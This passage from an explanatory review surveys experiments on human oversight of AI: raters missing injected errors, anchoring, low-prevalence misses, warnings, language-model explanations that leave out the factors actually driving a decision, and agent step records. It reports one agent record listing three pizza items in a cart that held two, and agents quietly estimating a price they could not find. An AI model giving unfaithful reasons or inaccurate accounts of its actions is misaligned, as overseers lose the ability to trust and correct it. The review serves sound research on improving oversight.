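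The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with injected errors at least 2 points away from the original. They analysed the 26 errors that a viewer could have verified from the video. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Their agreement averaged 2.73 for the injected errors and 3.85 for correct or nearly correct outputs.

Dong and colleagues summarise the difference with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for rejecting an output varies across its full range. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

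Suppose a rater gives agreement scores of 1, 3 and 4 to three wrong outputs, and 3, 4 and 5 to three correct ones. These make nine pairs of a wrong output and a correct one. The wrong output has the lower score in six pairs, the same score in two and the higher score in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (6 + 1) ÷ 9, or 0.78.

The raters' actual AUC was 0.77 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.80), which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 if suspicion is normally distributed with the same variance for correct and wrong outputs. They told wrong outputs from correct ones better than chance, but not reliably. If an agreement score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, they rejected 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. They rejected 51% of the wrong outputs that were too favorable to a video and 40% of those that were too critical.

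Raters changed only 21% of their ratings after an injected error, and 17% when the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their scores. But leaving a score alone was often the right response in this study, because raters had already recorded their own judgment and those who recognised the AI's error had no reason to change it. Of the ratings that changed after an injected error, only 17% moved towards the wrong score and away from the right one.

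The same silence would be harmful if the AI's score took effect unless somebody changed it, as the 5 out of 10 would in a school with automatic grading. Because reviewers can disagree with a score without correcting it, an organisation that wants to know whether they detect errors should ask how far they agree, as well as count their corrections.

The raters may also have noticed errors more easily because they had already scored the videos, so they could compare the AI's score with their own without having to find a flaw in its reasons. This comparison was only useful if their own scores were sound. One video about cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters, despite their teaching experience, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it.

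### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

A reviewer who misses an error at first might still learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians recruited through Prolific this chance in two experiments. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. Each saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

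The group labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect in either group, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

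| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels affected both the treatment and the final ratings (p < 0.001 for both). On average, physicians left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated. At these recovery rates, withholding the effective drug from them would have meant about seven fewer recoveries.

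Acting on the labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them. With the effective drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the "low" ones. About 19 of the "high" patients would then recover, compared with 14 of the "low" ones. A physician who counted recoveries by label would conclude that the AI was right, although her own prescriptions caused the difference. To test the label, she would have to compare recovery rates only among the patients she had treated.

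Those comparisons were also noisy, because each physician had so few treated patients that the difference between the two recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A physician with good reason to trust the AI could sensibly have kept some belief in the labels. Vinas and colleagues likewise accept that deference may have been reasonable, because the disease was unfamiliar, doctors are trained to follow established classifications, and nobody had told them whether this one was experimental.

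The ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. Physicians gave no drug to about 19 of the "low" patients and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet they rated the drug at 47 for this group. In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have ignored the untreated patients or thought they were being asked for that percentage.

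In the experiment that measured them, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability and their general attitude to AI didn't significantly predict whom they treated. In 2025 the same researchers had found a similar pattern among anonymous internet users, using labels that the researchers did not attribute to an AI. Being a doctor evidently did not prevent the mistake, which may be about labels in general rather than AI in particular.

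### Anchoring on the answer shown

On average, teachers moved away from the wrong recommended score of 5 but stopped short of the fair score, as anchoring would produce. The experiment can't confirm anchoring, however, because no group graded the same exercise without seeing a score. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from the 5 and how much from leniency or a different view of what the work deserved.

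Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change when people see the advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), some participants searched a mammogram before software marked the suspicious areas, while others saw the marks immediately. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. They may have benefited from looking twice as well as from first looking without being influenced by the marks. Berger and colleagues' comparison with the hybrid confirmation tree also showed that making an independent judgment first does not guarantee that people will use the advice well afterwards.

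Even with a readable rule, the reviewer still sees the recommendation, which can anchor her judgment. The same was true in the apartment experiments when participants could see the model's weights. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own judgment is a more direct remedy.

### Automation bias

The teacher experiment changed only the label on the score, so it provides unusually clean evidence that a score's source matters. But the effect was small and appeared only when the score was harsh. A general tendency to rely on machines should have affected lenient scores too.

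Deference alone does not prove automation bias either. Teachers who kept the 5 may have skipped the list, or they may have counted the answers and still deferred to the recommendation. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians followed the labels partly because of automation bias and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Their study had no group that received the same labels from a person, and it did not measure what the physicians attended to.

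The cost-benefit account of the maze experiments predicts that people skip the evidence when checking it takes too long. If so, a short rule should help by making the check quicker. The teachers' results suggest that this help is limited, because people may not check even when checking is easy. The teachers could check by counting five answers, which takes a few seconds, but they still left a large part of the error uncorrected.

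### Small errors

In the teaching-video study, raters caught 29% of injected 2-point errors, 41% of 3-point errors and 55% of 4-point errors. On the 1-to-5 scale, a 4-point error turns the best score into the worst or the reverse, yet raters did not register disagreement with nearly half of these. Some raters may still have had doubts, since a neutral 3 out of 5 for agreement did not count as a catch.

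The size of an error matters because experts disagree among themselves. When the raters worked alone, their scores for the same quality of the same video had a standard deviation of almost 1 point. A rater might therefore see a score 2 points from her own as a colleague's honest opinion. The three percentages are rough, however, because each size group contains only a few of the 26 errors, and the larger errors may have differed in other ways.

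A readable rule could help here when it replaces a judgment of degree with a yes-or-no condition. One of the ten qualities was whether the video asks the viewer questions. If the AI's rule were "no more than 2 points unless the video asks a question", a rater who remembered three questions would know that a score of 2 was wrong, even if 2 and 4 both seemed defensible as impressions. Pacing is harder to turn into such a condition. A rule such as "no more than 150 words a minute" would be easy to check but might be a poor measure of whether a beginner can keep up.

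### Rare errors

Every teacher in Goulas and colleagues' experiment saw a wrong score, and the teaching-video researchers altered more than a quarter of the AI's scores. A useful system would make mistakes much less often. Research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan, has found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed in a hospital that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without were added to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The percentage of these cancers missed was much higher in everyday work than in that session. *Individual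 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 30% for radiologists, citing this study, and of 40% or more for untrained people when at most one image in ten contains a target.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, including the mammogram study. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their criterion, c, rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the larger studies found smaller shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

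Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Her criterion can be at 0, midway between the two curves, or at 1, where she rejects only recommendations that look very suspicious.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 77% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 990) | 224 | 40 |

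At c = 0 she catches nearly four more errors but rejects 184 more correct recommendations, about 50 for each extra error caught. The stricter criterion is better unless a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. It can therefore be sensible for an expert to miss most of the rare errors, even if her employer expected her to catch them.

No participants in these experiments were asked to look for wrong recommendations, so applying the results to human oversight is an inference. The inference is plausible because a reviewer who approves hundreds of correct outputs in a row is in a similar position to a radiologist who sees hundreds of healthy scans.

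*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. Researchers have tried pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, but *Individual differences* reports that, of seven methods in one series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting extra test cases into a reader's queue did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

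Someone who inspects a model's rules separately from the case-by-case review might find a faulty condition, list the cases it affects and send only those for review. This is model-level detection, which the researchers in the apartment study did themselves. If half of the listed cases are wrong, errors are no longer rare for the reviewer, whereas reading a rule beside each case leaves them as rare as before.

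### Feedback that teaches too little

The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned each patient's outcome immediately and still believed the labels. Many reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, but this result suggests that missing feedback may not fully explain why they miss wrong recommendations. The physicians never learned what would have happened to a patient under the other choice. Because they treated most patients labeled "high," they had only a few untreated ones for comparison, about three on average with the effective drug.

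Feedback can increase misses when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Experiments that gave people a summary after a block of trials showed no such effect, but they all came from a single publication.

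Better feedback would have to include a fair comparison, such as recovery rates among treated patients with each label. With a readable rule, the reviewer would know which comparison to make. If the AI labelled patients under 50 "highly sensitive", a physician could compare younger and older patients who had received the drug, and might know of a reason why age shouldn't matter. With an invented disease, she could have relied only on the comparison, and would still have needed enough patients to make it.

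### Doing the task again instead of auditing it

Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong activity. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. Each participant received a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

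Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and realised they could not finish. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old grading habits. The groups thought of better strategies only afterwards, such as looking first at answers with zero or full points, at unusual answers, or at students who had narrowly failed.

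Some participants also felt uncomfortable about what they found. One looked for answers the AI had scored too high, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another thought extra points did no harm and preferred to save students from failing unfairly. If the Greek teachers felt the same, that would help explain why they left lenient scores further from the fair score than harsh ones.

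A readable rule looks most useful for addressing this cause. An auditor who knows how the AI awards points can work out where it will go wrong and go straight to those answers. For example, if the rule gives a point for mentioning a certain term, she can look for students who explained the idea in other words. Participants asked for the AI's grading policy, its confidence and the passages that had decided a grade. One suspected that knowing so little about the system had made it harder to switch from grading to overseeing.

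Faas and colleagues provide evidence about what reviewers want, but they did not count how many wrong grades people caught, and no group could see the rules while working. Wanting an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps. All eight sleep scorers praised explanations that did not clearly make them more accurate.

### Warnings as a partial remedy

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this in three experiments, the first with 175 students and the other two with 198 and 243 people from Prolific. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly. It misclassified all ten samples with one particular 60/40 mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified more samples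 without the AI.

The table gives the share of mistakes on the mixture that the AI got wrong. While the AI was on, a mistake meant following its advice.

| Experiment and information | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 175 students: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 175 students: neither statement | 29% | 19% |
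| 198 people: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 198 people: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 243 people: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 243 people: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 243 people: general warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong followed less of it than those who were told neither the error rate nor the accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI's advice. They made no more mistakes on the other samples, so they had not just become suspicious of all the advice. The paper recommends stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the groups that read each did not differ significantly. The general warning helped in the experiment with 198 people (p = 0.005).

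In the largest experiment, the same warning made no clear difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned users had an error rate of 32%, compared with 4% on the same samples for people who worked without the AI. Once the AI was off, warned users no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, but unwarned users still did. This suggests that the warning gave some protection against adopting the AI's mistake as a habit, but the evidence is weak because a direct comparison of warned and unwarned users found no significant difference.

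The group of students that estimated the AI's error rate most accurately still followed the most wrong advice. These students, who had read neither statement, estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, when the true figure was 17%. Monash University quotes Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, as saying that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers, but its effect on their grading is not yet known.

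A general warning that some of the advice is wrong does not identify which samples to distrust. The AI here wrongly calls samples with 40% dark cells positive, as if its rule were "positive if at least 40% of the cells are dark", while the participants' instructions required a majority. If participants had been able to read the AI's rule, they could have compared it with their instructions and seen that the threshold was wrong and which samples it would affect. The experiments did not include a group that was shown the rule. Including one would have been a favourable test for transparency, since the fault lay in the rule itself and the participants already knew the correct one.

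## Written reasons and action records from language models

The rule "positive if at least 40% of the cells are dark" shows its reader what produces the output. Users of many newer systems get written reasons instead. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, can recommend refusing a loan and then write a fluent paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may be sensible and true of the applicant, but they may not describe what led the model to recommend refusal.

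The reasons a language model writes for a recommendation resemble post-hoc explanations, except that the same model writes both the reasons and the recommendation, sometimes with the reasons first. The text a language model has already written influences what it writes next, so reasons that come first can affect the recommendation. However, they can still leave out something that affected it more.

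### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

Suppose a language model writes that a bank should refuse a loan because the applicant's debt repayments take 46% of her income. The bank can test this explanation by changing the file and running the model again. If it lowers the repayments to 20% and the model still recommends refusal, the high repayments were not *necessary* for that output. If it keeps the repayments at 46%, removes the other details and still gets a refusal, the high repayments were *sufficient*.

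The loan officer can work this out on paper with the points card. The applicant has 3 points for her new job and 2 for her repayments, and the bank refuses applicants with 5 or more. Removing either reason brings her below 5, so each is necessary but not sufficient for the refusal.

Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran tests of this kind on the factors that language models named in their explanations. When the models acted as advisers, 57.6% of responses left out a factor that was more necessary than the weakest one they named, and 58.1% left out one that was more sufficient. When the models monitored prompts, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The test is strict, because an explanation fails even if only its least important factor is wrong.

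In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), language models chose between options with several attributes and named one attribute as the deciding factor in each choice. The researchers also inferred the deciding attribute from the models' pattern of choices. The named and inferred attributes differed in 314 cases. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%.

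The models almost never named an attribute that the researchers had included as irrelevant, so the stated reasons were not arbitrary. But a faulty condition may not appear in such reasons, so a reviewer can't rely on them to find it, as she could with a points card. She can only check whether the reasons are true of the case and whether they justify the recommendation.

### Screening 48 health projects

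*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons in a real competition. MIT Solve, an organisation that connects social entrepreneurs with funding, had received 531 entries for a challenge on health equity. Between April and June 2024, 228 people screened 48 of these entries. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates.

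Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons for them. An entry had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regarded three as factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two as matters of judgment, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's. The people in the first column never saw its recommendations.

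| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendations influenced people whether or not they came with reasons. Adding reasons made a significant difference only for rejections on matters of judgment (p = 0.006), where people working alone disagreed with GPT-4 most. Factual claims are easier to check, since a screener can look for a prototype in the entry. But people already agreed with 82% of the factual rejections when they saw no reasons, which left less room for reasons to increase agreement.

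The overall effect of the recommendations did not differ significantly between experts and non-experts. The experts had experience with MIT Solve, but some may have known little about health care, so the comparison was a limited test of domain expertise.

People who clicked more while looking at an entry were more likely to override a factual rejection that came with reasons. Lane and colleagues suggest that closer engagement led to more scrutiny. People who already disagreed with the rejection may also have clicked more because they were looking for evidence to justify passing the entry.

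The entries had no known right answers, so none of these percentages is a hit rate, and agreeing with GPT-4 was not in itself a mistake. MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries, so the researchers set a threshold at which GPT-4 passed 42%. People working alone passed 68%. A screener who became stricter after reading GPT-4's reasons may have been doing what MIT Solve wanted.

The researchers therefore also compared the decisions with experts' assessments of the entries, but their conclusions differ between versions of the paper. In the April 2025 version, people who saw only recommendations chose better entries than people who also saw reasons and people who worked without AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that adding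 reasons to the recommendations did not improve decisions further.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the newest version, in which recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. People who saw reasons wrongly rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct decisions to go against a wrong recommendation. (Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates.)

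According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the panel had four members, and the reasons also led people to advance fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. This looks more like a general shift towards rejection than a loss of ability to tell good entries from bad. In all the versions, reasons did not improve on bare recommendations. It is less certain that the reasons cancelled the benefit of having recommendations.

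*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined predictions that could be checked against a right answer. According to its abstract, as reproduced by ScienceToStartup, written explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. The explanations, whether more or less persuasive, had no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggest that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

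### Checking an agent's record of its steps

An *agent* uses a language model to carry out a task rather than only make a recommendation. It works in several steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. The user can often read a record of these steps, with the agent's comments and screenshots. This record should be easier to check than a paragraph of reasons, because the reader can compare each comment with the matching screenshot.

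Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested such records in three studies of 12 people each. The participants worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves and could watch or correct the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

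Another task was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Even a complete record of the agent's actions would not list this missing step, so the reader would have to know that the section existed and notice that the agent had skipped it. The diabetes patient similarly had to notice a condition missing from the app's rule.

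The record could also be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, and the record listed all three items as in the cart. The participant believed the record, but the browser showed only two items.

Participants found the records long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. The researchers therefore designed three kinds of summary by hand and tested them in a second study, in which people judged answers the agent had already produced. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the evidence, and the third was a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

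People recognized wrong answers as wrong in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the checklist may have scored highest only because its tasks were easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can make an error at one step of a sound plan, and a flowchart of the plan may not show that error.

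### A faster display that caught no more errors

The display in the third study combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant comment or screenshot, and a coloured symbol showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original record. All the answers came from an agent running on GPT-5, and half were wrong.

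The paper reports accuracy of 72.9% with the original record and 77.1% with the new display. Readers can calculate the counts behind these figures from its published averages.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
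| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught exactly as many errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The new display probably saved time because people could go straight to the evidence for each requirement. But finding a passage quickly doesn't help if the passage is wrong. The researchers based the symbols on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a green tick even if the record wrongly described it as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to people's confidence. The bars in the insurance-clerk experiment also repeated the system's error.

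Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Several said the agent might have overlooked better sources, but they couldn't tell from the record whether it had. The checklist included the agent's assumptions, which participants found useful, but it could not include every source the agent had failed to consult.

With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain. When people caught an error, the 95% interval for the difference in time runs from about 1.5 standard deviations faster to 0.1 slower. The increase in confidence after accepting a wrong answer is borderline statistically significant. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

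### Hearing arguments for both answers

A person can also question a language model instead of reading a fixed explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in *Confirmation bias* whether questioning the model helps people who know it is usually right. Knowing this could lead to automation bias or confirmation bias.

In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could revise their answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, answered three of the four correctly.

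Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have done better by always giving the model's original answer, which was right 75% of the time (p = 0.007).

Participants rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, a hit rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of about 0.6. Even this hit rate overstates how well participants caught mistakes, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had misreported the answer, used outside knowledge or sources, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them.

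In one of two interventions, the researchers told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether another run of the model could answer more questions correctly by imitating the participant's way of questioning, so it did not directly reward right answers. Nobody earned it.

The other intervention showed half the participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the conversation improved their accuracy.

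Seeing both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer. It did not significantly help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.48), so it may mainly have made them more doubtful. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate than the other group's (p = 0.006).

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides further evidence for showing both sides. It measures *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a person accepts 72 of an AI's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, her false trust is 12 ÷ 84, or 14%, although she has accepted 60% of the wrong answers. In the experiment, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it argued both for and against it.

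Letting people look for outside evidence may not be enough to help them detect errors. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its answers, but the guidance gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

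In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants did well partly by answering the questions they knew and following the model on the rest. If so, people caught the model's mistakes because they knew things it didn't, and this advantage will shrink as models learn more.
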